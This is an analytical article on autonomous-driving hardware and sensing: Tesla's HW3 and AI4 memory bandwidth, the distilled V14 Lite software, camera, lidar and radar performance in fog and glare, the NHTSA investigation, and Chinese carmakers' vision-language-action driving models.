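Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can move to and from its memory each second. It matters because a large network doesn't fit inside the processor. *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* (Patel and Kostovic, 2023), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes three neural-network cores on each AI4 chip, each with 32 megabytes of internal storage, or about 100 megabytes in all. A network with 1 billion parameters takes up 1,000 megabytes at one byte per parameter, so most of it has to stay in separate memory chips.

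To process a camera frame, the chip loads the parameters of the network's first layer, does the calculation, and then overwrites those parameters with the next layer's. By the time it reaches the last layer, the first layer's parameters are gone. When the next frame arrives, the chip has to load everything again. The bandwidth this requires is

*B* = *N* × *b* × *r* × *f*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bytes per parameter, *r* is how many times the chip reads each parameter per frame, and *f* is the number of frames per second. At one byte per parameter, one reading per frame and 36 frames a second, a network with 1 billion parameters needs 36 gigabytes per second (GB/s). One with 5 billion needs 180 GB/s.

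The images from the eight cameras need much less bandwidth, under 3 GB/s at two bytes per pixel. The network's intermediate results can add considerably more, so the formula gives a minimum.

A faster processor doesn't help if it has to wait for data from memory. By Patel and Kostovic's figures, an AI4 chip can perform about 122 trillion operations a second but read only 224 billion bytes, or about 540 operations for every byte. If a layer uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition, the processor is idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Many older image networks avoided this problem by applying the same few parameters at every position in the picture, so each parameter read from memory was used in thousands of operations. That may be why a modest bandwidth seemed acceptable when Tesla designed HW3.

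Musk blamed a newer kind of network, the autoregressive transformer, for which he said "memory bandwidth is the choke point". Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. An autoregressive one produces its output in pieces and uses each piece to calculate the next, so it has to read its parameters from memory again for every piece. A data centre can use each reading for many users' requests, but a car has only its own frames to process.

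For such networks, a computer's TOPS figure can be misleading. Patel and Kostovic expected Nvidia's Thor, a computer for carmakers, to have more than 15 times the computing power of AI4. But Electrek gives Thor's memory bandwidth as about 273 GB/s, only about a fifth more than the 224 GB/s of an AI4 chip.

### Three times or eight times

Musk's factor of eight is higher than the published specifications imply. Patel and Kostovic calculated in 2023 that AI4 had about 3.3 times the bandwidth of HW3, which is consistent with the 68 GB/s per chip that Tesla announced for HW3 in 2019. Electrek puts AI4's bandwidth at about 384 GB/s, which would still be only 5.6 times that of HW3.

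Musk explained the discrepancy at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said Tesla had designed HW3 to have a third of AI4's bandwidth, but a flaw had reduced its effective bandwidth to an eighth of AI4's. He blamed another company's circuit design, which Tesla had used in the chip's network controller, and called the problem something like a hardware defect. He did not name the company or say when Tesla had found the flaw.

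An eighth of AI4's 224 GB/s is 28 GB/s, about 41 per cent of the bandwidth Tesla had announced for HW3. In June, Musk had put HW3's effective bandwidth at about 15 per cent of AI4's, which would be 34 GB/s. Both calculations assume that AI4 reaches its full 224 GB/s in use. Memory rarely does, so HW3's true bandwidth could be even lower.

| Computer | Bandwidth per chip | Largest network it could read once per frame |
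|---|---|---|
| HW3, with the flaw | 28 GB/s | 0.8 billion parameters |
| HW3, as announced | 68 GB/s | 1.9 billion parameters |
| AI4 | 224 GB/s | 6.2 billion parameters |

The last column again assumes one byte per parameter and 36 frames a second. Tesla does not publish the sizes of its networks, so nobody outside the company can check these limits against the real software. If the news service 网通社 is right that version 15 has about 10 billion parameters and its predecessor had about 1 billion, the earlier network would need 36 GB/s. That would be within the bandwidth Tesla announced for HW3, but more than HW3 can provide with the flaw.

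By the same calculation, version 15 would need 360 GB/s, which is more than AI4 has. AI4 runs version 15 anyway, so Tesla must be reducing the bandwidth each chip needs. It could store each parameter in half a byte, run parts of the network less often, or use only some of the parameters for each frame. The two chips could also take alternate frames, which would halve the load on each. Some of these methods might work on HW3 too, so the table is a better guide to proportions than to absolute limits.

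Tesla had previously said that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected, as 凤凰网 notes, which would make HW3 an example of software outgrowing a sound computer. But if the flaw was the main cause of HW3's shortcomings, HW3 was partly a faulty product. Tesla's driverless taxis were running variants of version 14.3 in April 2026, and if their network has about 1 billion parameters, an HW3 without the flaw might have had enough bandwidth to run it. It would still have had less than a third of AI4's bandwidth, so it probably couldn't have run the much larger version 15.

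### A smaller network for the older cars

HW3 owners were still on version 12.6 in the spring of 2026, when AI4 cars already had version 14. Tesla narrowed the gap with distillation, which means training a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Engineers run the teacher on a large collection of clips and store its outputs. They then adjust the student's parameters to minimise

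*L* = average over all clips *x* of *D*(*T*(*x*), *S*(*x*)),

where *T*(*x*) and *S*(*x*) are the outputs of the teacher and the student for a clip, and *D* measures the difference between them.

The student can learn more this way than from human driving alone. A recording contains only the path the driver took, while a teacher may rate several, for instance giving 60 per cent to going round a puddle, 35 per cent to driving through it slowly and 5 per cent to stopping. The student then learns that the second choice was nearly as good as the first. The teacher can also supply good answers for clips in which the human drove badly, and the student can pick up habits the teacher acquired through reinforcement learning without repeating that training.

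But a much smaller network usually can't match its teacher everywhere, and the formula averages the error over all clips. A large error in one clip out of 100,000 adds no more to the average than a tiny error in every clip. Training therefore favours common situations, and the student is likely to lose some of the teacher's skill in rare events unless engineers give clips of those events extra weight. Tesla has not said whether it does this.

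Tesla began releasing the distilled software, V14 Lite, to early users on 29 June 2026. Elluswamy said it transferred AI4's driving behaviour to both the cameras and the computer of the older cars, according to Alvarez's *Tesla releases FSD V14 Lite for Hardware 3 vehicles* (2026). The older front cameras have 1.2 megapixels and the newer ones have 5, according to Patel and Kostovic. V14 Lite therefore has to reproduce the AI4 software's decisions from less detailed images.

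V14 Lite kept most of the features of the full version. The cars can now park, pull out of a parking space and reverse, and owners can choose whether a trip ends in a car park, on the street, in a driveway or at the kerb. Tesla's release notes also describe smoother steering, fewer needless slowdowns and better reactions to pedestrians and to cars that cut in. Alvarez concludes that HW3 cars now lack only a path to unsupervised driving.

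That conclusion is about features, and two cars with the same features can differ greatly in how often they make a dangerous mistake. Elluswamy said that V14 Lite had "significantly improved safety", but Tesla has published no takeover rates to compare it with the full version. One owner who drove with V14 Lite for an hour called it a clear improvement on version 12.6.4. Even so, the older cars gained new abilities without any change to their computer or cameras, which suggests that HW3's computer was not the only thing limiting their driver assistance. Older Model S and Model X cars had still not received the update in September (Anisimova, 2026, *Older Tesla Model S and Model X will receive a major update*).

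The new software may also have overloaded some of the computers. In August 2026 many owners reported that their HW3 computers had overheated or failed after the update, and some needed a replacement, according to OECD's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures*. Running a more demanding network could plausibly produce more heat. But the entry is a machine-generated summary of news reports, gives no failure rate and says that some of the faults began before the update. The oldest of these computers were also about seven years old.

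### Replacing the computer and the cameras

In April 2026 Musk offered HW3 owners who had bought FSD two ways to get AI4. They could take a discounted trade-in for a car with AI4, or Tesla could replace the computer and cameras in their current car. The replacement involves taking the car partly apart, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla to retrofit HW3 cars with AI4 computer and cameras*. Musk said ordinary service centres would be too slow, so he proposed small factories in major cities. He did not say whether owners would have to pay.

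The plan soon became vaguer. In July Musk said it would make more sense to skip AI4 and give the older cars a later computer, but he named no date or price. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla skipped a question about free upgrades that shareholders had ranked fifth, but answered some that ranked lower. At the December meeting Musk mentioned only a discount on a new Tesla and a free transfer of the FSD package. By then about 9,500 owners from 42 countries had joined a Dutch-based group that is preparing legal action, according to WinFuture.

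AI4 cars have sharper cameras as well as a better computer, so comparing them with older cars can't isolate the effect of memory bandwidth. Musk did not explain why a retrofit must include cameras. The old ones may supply too little detail for unsupervised driving, or Tesla may have trained the AI4 network on 5-megapixel images and not want to maintain a second version for cars with the new computer and old cameras. V14 Lite shows that Tesla can train a network for the old cameras, but only for supervised driving.

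HW3 is nevertheless a clear counterexample to the claim that the computers already in cars could run software good enough for the job. It also weakens Karpathy's remark that Tesla has a software problem, since no update is likely to make these four million cars driverless. The limit did not last long for new cars, because Tesla began installing AI4 in February 2023, more than three years before Musk ruled out HW3. Putting a better chip into new cars is fairly easy, but replacing the computer in millions of cars that customers already own is so much harder that Tesla has not committed to it.

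### Whether AI4 will be enough

Sceptics expect the same thing to happen to AI4. Electrek points out that Tesla now says about AI4 what it once said about HW3, and is already planning a successor. Musk announced that successor, AI4 Plus, on the April call in which he ruled out HW3. It will have 32 gigabytes of memory per chip, up from 16 in AI4, and about 10 per cent more computing power and bandwidth. He expected production to start in mid-2027.

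AI4 Plus would do little about memory bandwidth, the limit that stopped HW3. With 10 per cent more bandwidth, the largest network the chip could read once per frame would grow only from 6.2 to 6.8 billion parameters. AI4's present 16 gigabytes could already hold 16 billion, so doubling the memory would help mainly if the network used different parameters for different frames. Electrek takes the extra memory as a sign that Tesla's engineers find AI4 constraining. That is possible, but Musk described the change as a move to a newer generation of memory, so Tesla may have reasons unrelated to driving.

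Reports about another version, AI4.5, conflict. Electrek reported that Tesla had quietly begun shipping it in January 2026 in Model Y cars from California, apparently with three chips instead of AI4's two. According to WinFuture, Tesla has reportedly cancelled it because of problems with memory bandwidth. If WinFuture is correct, bandwidth was also a problem in Tesla's hardware after HW3.

The growth of Tesla's networks supports the sceptics more than the list of planned computers does. If the networks followed the pattern in Waymo's experiments, each tenfold increase in computing power for training would require about 4.3 times the bandwidth in the car, other things being equal. Patel and Kostovic argued in 2023 that Tesla had to keep its networks small enough for the car, and that small networks stop improving before they have used all the data the fleet can supply. A weak computer can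 therefore reduce the advantage of a large fleet. But distillation and more compact parameters let a company run a more capable network on the same chip, and version 15 seems to be an example.

Tesla could eventually turn to its AI5 chip. The company expects AI5 to have about ten times the computing power of AI4 and to enter volume production in the second quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). It intends to use the chip first in its Optimus robots and in data centres. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla has reduced AI5's memory capacity to produce more chips, and that Musk says the effect on performance is negligible. WinFuture mentions a report that AI5 currently uses so much electricity that it could shorten a car's range, and that Tesla is considering a version for cars that uses less.

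Musk answers sceptics that cars don't need AI5 yet, because AI4 can drive unsupervised at "far greater than human safety levels". Tesla's driverless taxis give this some support, since they use AI4. But owners of AI4 cars still have to supervise. In April Musk guessed that they would get unsupervised driving in the fourth quarter of 2026. He attributed the wait to software, saying that Tesla knew of improvements to the network that would make it safer, and that it would be wrong to release unsupervised driving on a very large scale before finishing them. By October, Lambert reports, Elluswamy was promising unsupervised driving with version 15, around the second quarter of 2027.

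## Glare, fog and darkness: what lidar and radar add to cameras

A newer computer lets a car run a larger network, but no network can find a pedestrian whom fog has completely hidden from the cameras. But many images that look useless to a person still contain traces of the pedestrian. If the car fails to brake in those cases, the software is at least partly at fault. Dongchedi ran its tests in fair weather, so they could not distinguish the two cases, and other evidence is needed.

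### How each sensor fails

A camera pixel counts photons up to a limit. Direct sun can push it to that limit, where it records the same value whatever is in front of it. Below the limit, glare only adds noise. Suppose a pixel collects 1,000 photons from the background and 1,100 from a pedestrian's coat. The count varies randomly by about its square root, or about 32 photons, so the difference of 100 stands out. If light scattered by a dirty windscreen adds 20,000 photons, the random variation rises to about 145 and hides the coat in any single pixel. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the variation to about 14.5, so software could detect the coat again.

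In the dark, a person in dark clothes beyond the headlights' reach may reflect too few photons to stand out from the noise in a camera's image. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Mud on the lens blocks part of the view.

Fog multiplies an object's contrast by exp(−*σd*), where *d* is the distance to the object and *σ* measures the density of the fog. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. If that distance is 50 metres, *σ* is 0.06 per metre.

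Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. But its pulses have to cross the fog twice, and the strength of the echo is proportional to

*ρ* × exp(−2*σR*) / *R*²,

where *R* is the distance and *ρ* is the share of the light that the surface reflects. Take a lidar that in clear air can just detect a dark coat, with a *ρ* of 10 per cent, at 200 metres. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, it would detect the same coat at only about 31 metres, and a white coat with a *ρ* of 80 per cent at about 43. In uniform fog, then, this lidar is no better than a camera.

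Heavy rain weakens the pulses in the same way, and the drops add false echoes. Polished black paint might return only 1 per cent of the light, which would cut the range in clear air from 200 metres to 63. A mirror-like surface can reflect the pulse away, so the lidar receives no echo or misplaces the object.

Fog hardly affects radar, because radar waves are about 4 millimetres long and fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller. The long waves also make radar's picture coarse. An antenna 10 centimetres wide can separate objects about 2.2 degrees apart, or 3.9 metres at 100 metres, which is wider than a lane. Radar therefore has trouble telling whether a stopped car is in the lane or beside it. A stopped car also approaches at the same speed as every bridge, road sign and drain cover, so many older systems ignored echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for all of them. Radars with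 larger antenna arrays reduce both problems.

### How cameras infer distance

Two cameras a known distance apart can measure distance by triangulation. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the distance *Z* is

*Z* = *fB*/*d*,

where *B* is the gap between the cameras, *f* is the focal length in pixels and *d* is now the shift between the images in pixels. A small error *δd* in the shift causes an error in distance of about

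*δZ* = *Z*² × *δd*/(*fB*),

so the error grows with the square of the distance. A camera with 20 pixels per degree, like the one in the calculation of Krafcik's eyesight figure, has a focal length of about 1,150 pixels. If the software matches the images to within a quarter of a pixel, the errors are:

| Distance | Cameras 10 cm apart | Cameras 1.2 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.2 m | 0.02 m |
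| 50 m | 5.4 m | 0.45 m |
| 100 m | 22 m | 1.8 m |

Lidar's error stays at a few centimetres over the same range. In IEEE Spectrum's 2021 article *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell, said Tesla's front cameras were too close together to triangulate distance. He thought Tesla probably trained a neural network to estimate distance from visual cues instead.

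Such a network can do much better than the figures in the first column of the table. A car 1.8 metres wide is about 21 pixels wide in the image at 100 metres. Cars differ in width by perhaps 8 per cent either way, so width alone gives the distance to within about 8 metres. The network can also use motion to estimate the time left before a collision, without knowing the car's distance or real size. If the car's image grows from 20.7 to 23 pixels wide in half a second, the time left is 0.5 × 20.7/2.3, or 4.5 seconds.

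Leaf Jiang, whose company NODAR sells triangulating cameras, objects that learned cues to distance fail in ambiguous scenes. His example is telling an adult at 50 metres from a child at 25, who may look equally tall. Software can usually tell them apart by where their feet meet the road. For a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, the adult's feet are 32 pixels below the horizon and the child's are 64. But if the nose of the car tilts up or down by half a degree and the software misses it, the adult could seem to be at 38 or 73 metres. A parked car may also hide the feet. The cues are weakest for objects of unfamiliar size and shape, such as an overturned trailer, and these also have the fewest training examples.

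*Camera-Only Bird's Eye View Perception* (2025) gives a rough idea of the remaining gap. Its camera system performed 92 per cent as well as lidar-based systems at detecting objects and 85 per cent as well at mapping the surroundings. It lagged mainly in estimating distances accurately, particularly for faraway objects and in bad conditions.

### The American investigation

NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, has been investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility since October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million Teslas (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency has to complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026). The case is based on nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

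The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when its cameras can no longer see properly and doesn't warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar would probably prevent such failures, at least when the vehicle ahead is moving, because fog and dust barely weaken the radar echo from a large metal object like a car.

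The defect as NHTSA defines it is nevertheless in the software. A car can slow down or hand over to the driver when its software detects poor visibility, even if no network could recover the missing image. Tesla began developing an update to this detection in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It would probably not have helped in the other six, though a better update might have.

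NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) separates the conditions a car can counteract from those it can't: fog, airborne dust and the worst glare. A car can use wipers in ordinary rain, headlights in darkness, and a change of camera exposure in some bright light.

NHTSA also asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the contents are not public. Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including the one about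 this document.

Nine crashes are few compared with the 830 major collisions Tesla had reported in North America with FSD engaged. The two counts cover different periods and kinds of crash, and NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. Even so, poor visibility seems to cause only a small share of crashes while a driver is supervising. The share could be much larger in cars with no driver to take over in fog.

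### Mark Rober's wall

The best-known test of cameras against lidar appears in a YouTube video that Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, published in March 2025. He tested whether a Tesla Model Y and a Lexus fitted with a Luminar lidar system would stop for a child-sized dummy. Both cars stopped for a dummy standing in the road, for one that moved out suddenly and for one in front of bright lights. The Lexus also stopped in every other test, but the Tesla hit the dummy in artificial fog and under a heavy spray of water, and drove through a wall painted to look like the road continuing behind it.

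Rober used Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system, not FSD. The video is therefore poor evidence of how well Tesla's best software drove at the time. One run on each set-up would also be weak evidence for any system.

The fog test also differs from the wall test because the camera received little or no information about the dummy, so FSD could have avoided it only by slowing down beforehand. Lidar does better in a short bank of dense fog than in fog that fills the whole road. A bank that leaves 5 per cent of the contrast for a camera weakens a lidar echo about 400-fold. But in clear air, a light-coloured dummy at 20 metres returns an echo 800 times as strong as a dark coat at 200 metres, so the lidar in the earlier example would still detect the dummy through the bank.

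Camera video contains enough information to distinguish the painted wall from a real road. As the car approaches, everything on a flat wall grows at the same rate, including the painted horizon, whereas a real horizon stays the same size. A network that misses this difference has a software problem. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with FSD. A Model Y with HW3 did not stop, but a Cybertruck with AI4 and FSD version 13 did. Both used only cameras. The Cybertruck had sharper cameras, newer software and a faster computer, so the test does not show which of these mattered.

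### Altered images in a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested bad conditions more systematically. They fitted a Volkswagen Passat with cameras and lidars and drove it at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars and no lane markings. Software altered the sensor data before it reached the driving system, imitating 72 kinds of disturbance at several strengths. They tested two separate systems, a small network that steers from camera images and a modular stack that uses lidar.

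Artificial glare made the camera car turn too little in bends at the three highest of five strengths. Darkening the image caused a failure only at the highest strength. The lidar car was no safer in the conditions simulated for it. Fog led to a collision at all three strengths, rain caused failures at all three, and strong sunlight caused failures at two. The two sensors can't be compared directly in fog because the camera's fog and rain effects were too slow to compute while driving. The two driving systems also differed in almost everything besides their sensors.

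In the most informative part of the study, Lambertenghi and colleagues kept the same camera and changed only the network's training, adding an altered copy of each training image. They drove the original and retrained versions through real sun glare, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and wet roads, three times in each condition. The original completed one of its 12 runs and the retrained version completed all 12. Even with mud and glare, the images must have contained enough information to steer by, which the original network had failed to use.

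This is strong evidence that a camera often still captures useful detail when it seems blinded. But the task was easy. The network only had to steer along a street it had trained on, at walking to cycling speed, and did not control the brakes. Following the edge of a road takes much less detail than spotting a pedestrian against the sun.

The study is also a reason to distrust bad-weather tests that use recordings. None of the five alterations that most disturbed the camera network's output on recorded images was among the five that caused the most failures on the road. Artificial raindrops at full strength did not stop the original network, but real ones stopped it in all three runs.

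### The same model with and without lidar

Simulators allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can train almost the same model with different sensors and test how each version drives. Most researchers use CARLA, an open-source simulator whose driving score runs from 0 to 100. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each collision or traffic offence.

The model in *TransFuser* (2022) scored 61.2 with cameras and lidar, while a related version without lidar scored 45.2. Nearly all of the gain came from completing more of the route, 87 per cent compared with 66. The penalty factor was almost the same, 0.71 with lidar and 0.72 without, so the lidar version got further but did not drive more cleanly.

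By 2026 the gap could be much smaller. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a model for roadworks, where cones and barriers contradict the painted lanes. On 211 simulated routes in clear weather, fog and storms, it scored 63.0 with one camera and 64.4 with lidar added. TransFuser++, a descendant of the 2022 model, also uses lidar but scored 26.1 on the same routes. Sahu and colleagues designed their model for roadworks, so comparing it with TransFuser++ is not a fair test of the sensors, but the result shows how little lidar helps a network that misinterprets the scene.

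*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) improved the driving model TransFuser++ without changing its sensors. The model learns by imitating an automatic expert that knows the position of everything in the simulated town, including cars the model can't see. The expert therefore brakes for hidden dangers and drives confidently in the dark, but the model's sensors don't provide enough information to justify either behavior. *LEAD* made the expert ignore whatever was out of view and slow down at night or in heavy rain, which raised the model's score on long routes from 22.5 to 34.1. Changing how the model receives its route raised the score to 42.1.

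Better training and design nearly doubled the score with no new sensors. When Nguyen and colleagues then compared sensor suites, cameras with both lidar and radar still did best. Their change to the expert is also relevant to Tesla's crashes in fog, because a network that learns by imitation will slow down in poor visibility only if the drivers it imitates do.

Adding lidar data does not always improve performance. *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026) describes a model that uses lidar to choose which parts of the camera images to process. When the researchers also fed features learned from the lidar into the planner, its average path error rose from 0.520 to 0.569 metres, even though the model had 24 per cent more parameters. Yet removing the lidar-measured 3D positions attached to the image parts raised the error by 84 per cent. These results came from open-loop tests, as did those for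 *PRIX* (2025), a camera-only model that rivals the best systems with several sensors.

The simulators probably undervalue radar. *SpaRC-AD* (2025), which adds radar to a camera model, notes that the simulated radar is sparse, simplified and limited to 50 metres, whereas real radar can detect objects more than 150 metres away.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its main argument for relying on cameras is that different sensors sometimes disagree. Musk has asked which to trust when lidar or radar contradicts the cameras, and he told Electrek's editor that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". Karpathy reported in 2021 that the camera-only system, trained on 1.5 petabytes of video, outperformed the earlier system with radar.

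In theory a second sensor can't make an estimate worse. If the two have independent errors of known size *s*₁ and *s*₂, weighting each by 1/*s*² gives a combined error *s* with

1/*s*² = 1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²,

which is always smaller than either. Suppose a camera puts an obstacle at 92 metres, give or take 8, and a radar puts it at 100, give or take 0.5. The combined estimate is 99.97 metres, so the radar wins without any dispute. The trouble comes when the radar's echo is really from a bridge above the road. The radar is just as precise about the bridge, and software that trusts it will brake for nothing. Musk's argument therefore applies to a sensor whose mistakes the software can't recognise, which was a fair description of the coarse radars of 2021. He conceded to Electrek that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek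 replies that they are now everywhere.

Tesla's second argument concerns raw data. A normal camera compresses its photon counts into a picture with 256 levels of brightness, while the raw signal may have 4,096. If a full pixel holds about 41,000 photons and the levels are evenly spaced, each level covers 160 photons in the picture and 10 in the raw data. The pedestrian's coat in the glare example differed from the background by 100 photons, so the raw data would preserve a difference that the picture could lose. According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The arithmetic supports an improvement but not elimination, because a full pixel can't count any more photons. Raw data also can't restore light that fog has scattered away.

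The third argument, that people drive with their eyes, is true, but a sensible driver slows down or stops in fog. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a damp road, after a delay of half a second, can stop within 50 metres from 72 km/h and within 20 metres from 43 km/h. Cameras can therefore be safe in fog if the car estimates how far it can see and slows down accordingly, although a slow car may be hit from behind. NHTSA has asked Tesla to justify publicity that suggests FSD has no such limits, including statements that it "can drive in whiteout conditions" and, from Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions".

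People also crash in fog and glare, but the public is likely to expect more from a car with no driver. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, who has worked on camera-based driving, told IEEE Spectrum that missing an occasional pedestrian is tolerable in a braking system that assists a driver, but not in a car that has complete control.

### What a second sensor is worth

Pollefeys also said that the chance of three different sensors making the same mistake at once is vanishingly small. This holds if their failures are independent. If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, both will then miss the same one only once in a million. But fog affects both sensors, so their failures are not fully independent.

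Suppose 1 per cent of obstacles appear in dense fog. A camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 10,000 in clear air and one in ten in fog, while a radar misses one in 100 in any weather. On average, the camera and the lidar each miss about one in 910, so the radar misses about nine times as many obstacles as either.

| Sensors | All miss it, if failures were independent | All miss it, with fog in common |
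|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1 in 910 | 1 in 910 |
| Camera and lidar | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Camera and radar | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| All three | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 1 million |

Because the camera and lidar share a weakness, they fail together 83 times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest. The radar is by far the poorest sensor, but it complements the camera better than the lidar does because it fails at different times from the camera. In glare or darkness, the lidar would complement the camera better for the same reason.

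Software can also be a weakness that all the sensors share. If the network misses one in 10,000 obstacles that the sensors have clearly registered, adding more sensors can't bring the car's miss rate below one in 10,000. This is probably why the Leapmotor drove into a truck at night despite its lidar. Extra sensors are worth their cost only once the software makes few enough mistakes.

Fusion also requires deciding how many sensors must report an obstacle before the car brakes. If one is enough, the car gets the full protection in the table but also brakes for every sensor's false alarms. If two must agree, it loses that protection when one of them can't detect the obstacle.

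Musk and his critics could both be right about radar. If a radar caused one needless minor collision from behind every 5 million km and prevented one fatal crash in fog every 100 million km, removing it would avoid 20 minor collisions for each fatal crash it allowed. The car would crash less often overall but have more fatal crashes.

Such a trade is hard to detect from average scores. A failure that occurs on one route in 1,000 has an 81 per cent chance of never appearing in 211 simulated routes, so the 1.4 points that lidar added in the roadworks test are a poor guide to its value in an emergency. To measure that value, researchers would have to stage many obstacles in real fog, low sun and darkness, and test the same car with and without its lidar and radar.

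## Xpeng, Huawei and Li Auto: new software and changing sensors

Xpeng, Li Auto and Huawei all rewrote their driving software between 2024 and 2026, but Xpeng removed lidar, Li Auto kept it and Huawei added more. If software explains the gap between the Chinese systems and Tesla's in Dongchedi's tests, all three should have improved, including Xpeng's without lidar. The price of the equipment also matters, because the comparison would be weaker evidence if cost had forced the companies' sensor choices.

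### What the equipment costs

Boss, the car that won the Pentagon's contest in 2007, had a spinning Velodyne lidar that sold for about $75,000. In November 2024 the Chinese company Hesai, the world's largest lidar maker, told Reuters that it would sell its next automotive lidar for under $200, half the price of its previous one. Hesai's lidar scans only the area ahead, while Velodyne's scanned in every direction, but three of Hesai's could cover the full circle for under $600.

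Chip makers rarely publish what carmakers pay them, but the price of a complete driving system puts an upper limit on the price of its chips. Zhuoyu, a supplier that split off from the drone maker DJI, says city driving needs only about 100 TOPS. Its city system reportedly costs under 7,000 yuan, or about $1,000 (recodechinaai, 2025, *Meet Tesla FSD's Fiercest Competitors in China*). That would be about 6 per cent of the price of Xpeng's cheapest model, the $16,800 Mona.

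Such equipment reached very cheap cars in February 2025, when BYD made its God's Eye system standard at no extra charge on most of its range, including the Seagull, a hatchback that cost 69,800 yuan (under $10,000). The cheapest version of God's Eye has no lidar, and at first it could follow a navigation route only on highways. More expensive BYDs have up to three lidars. By August 2026, 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China had driver assistance and more than 30 per cent could follow a route, according to ministry figures in 华尔街见闻's *小鹏给智驾加上“时间记忆”* (2026).

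Price, then, largely no longer limits driver assistance, but cheap chips make the software harder to write. Momenta, whose customers include BMW and Toyota, can run its system on Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride chips, which are less powerful than Nvidia's Orin. Its rival Haomo.AI has ceased operations, and a person familiar with the matter told recodechinaai that Haomo had failed to build a reliable system on the same Qualcomm chips. If that single anonymous account is right, the chips were good enough for Momenta's software but not for Haomo's.

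### How a vision-language-action model drives

Xpeng and Li Auto adopted end-to-end networks and later switched to vision-language-action models (VLAs). A plain end-to-end network learns from recordings of driving. Engineers build a VLA by taking a network that has already learned from huge collections of text and pictures and training it to drive. A VLA might therefore be able to read a handwritten board across the lane that says "bridge closed, use farm track", while a plain network would need recordings of something similar.

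In a VLA, a vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens. A large transformer processes these together with tokens for the route and any request from the driver, such as "pull over somewhere here". An action module then turns the transformer's output into a path. If engineers train all the parts together, a VLA is also an end-to-end stack.

Some VLAs describe the scene or their reasoning in words before they choose a path. This takes time because the computer must read the model's parameters again for each token. If the model has 2 billion parameters of one byte each, a 40-token explanation requires reading 80 gigabytes. Nvidia's Thor computer reads memory at 273 GB/s, so this takes 0.29 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

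Words also lose detail. "The car ahead is turning" leaves out the car's angle and speed, much as a modular stack's object list leaves out whatever it has no entry for. Liu Xianming, who runs Xpeng's General Intelligence Center, considers language a bottleneck in a driving model (McDee, 2026, *How XPeng uses a $500 million budget to redefine autonomous EVs*). Xpeng's second-generation VLA therefore turns images into actions without first putting the scene into words, which makes it more like a plain end-to-end network than its name suggests.

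Xpeng's action module uses a method called flow matching, which avoids a common problem with imitation. Suppose half the drivers in the training clips pass an obstacle 1.5 metres to the left and half pass it 1.5 metres to the right. A network that outputs one path and minimises its average squared error will choose the middle, and hit the obstacle. Flow matching starts instead from a random path *x*₀ and moves it gradually towards a path *x*₁ that a driver took. At each stage *t* between 0 and 1, the path is

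*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁,

and the network learns to predict the direction *x*₁ − *x*₀ from *x*ₜ, *t* and the scene. On the road, different random starts lead to different complete paths, some to the left and some to the right. Xpeng uses reinforcement learning to teach the system which of these paths is most like a human's, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026).

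### Xpeng without lidar

In November 2024, Xpeng launched the P7+, its first car designed around the new vision system. Cars with its own Turing chips reached customers in mid-2025, and the second-generation VLA followed in March 2026. Electrek reports that the company trained that model on 100 million clips of what it calls "extreme driving scenarios". At 30 seconds each, the clips would total about 833,000 hours, roughly 100 times NVIDIA's largest training set.

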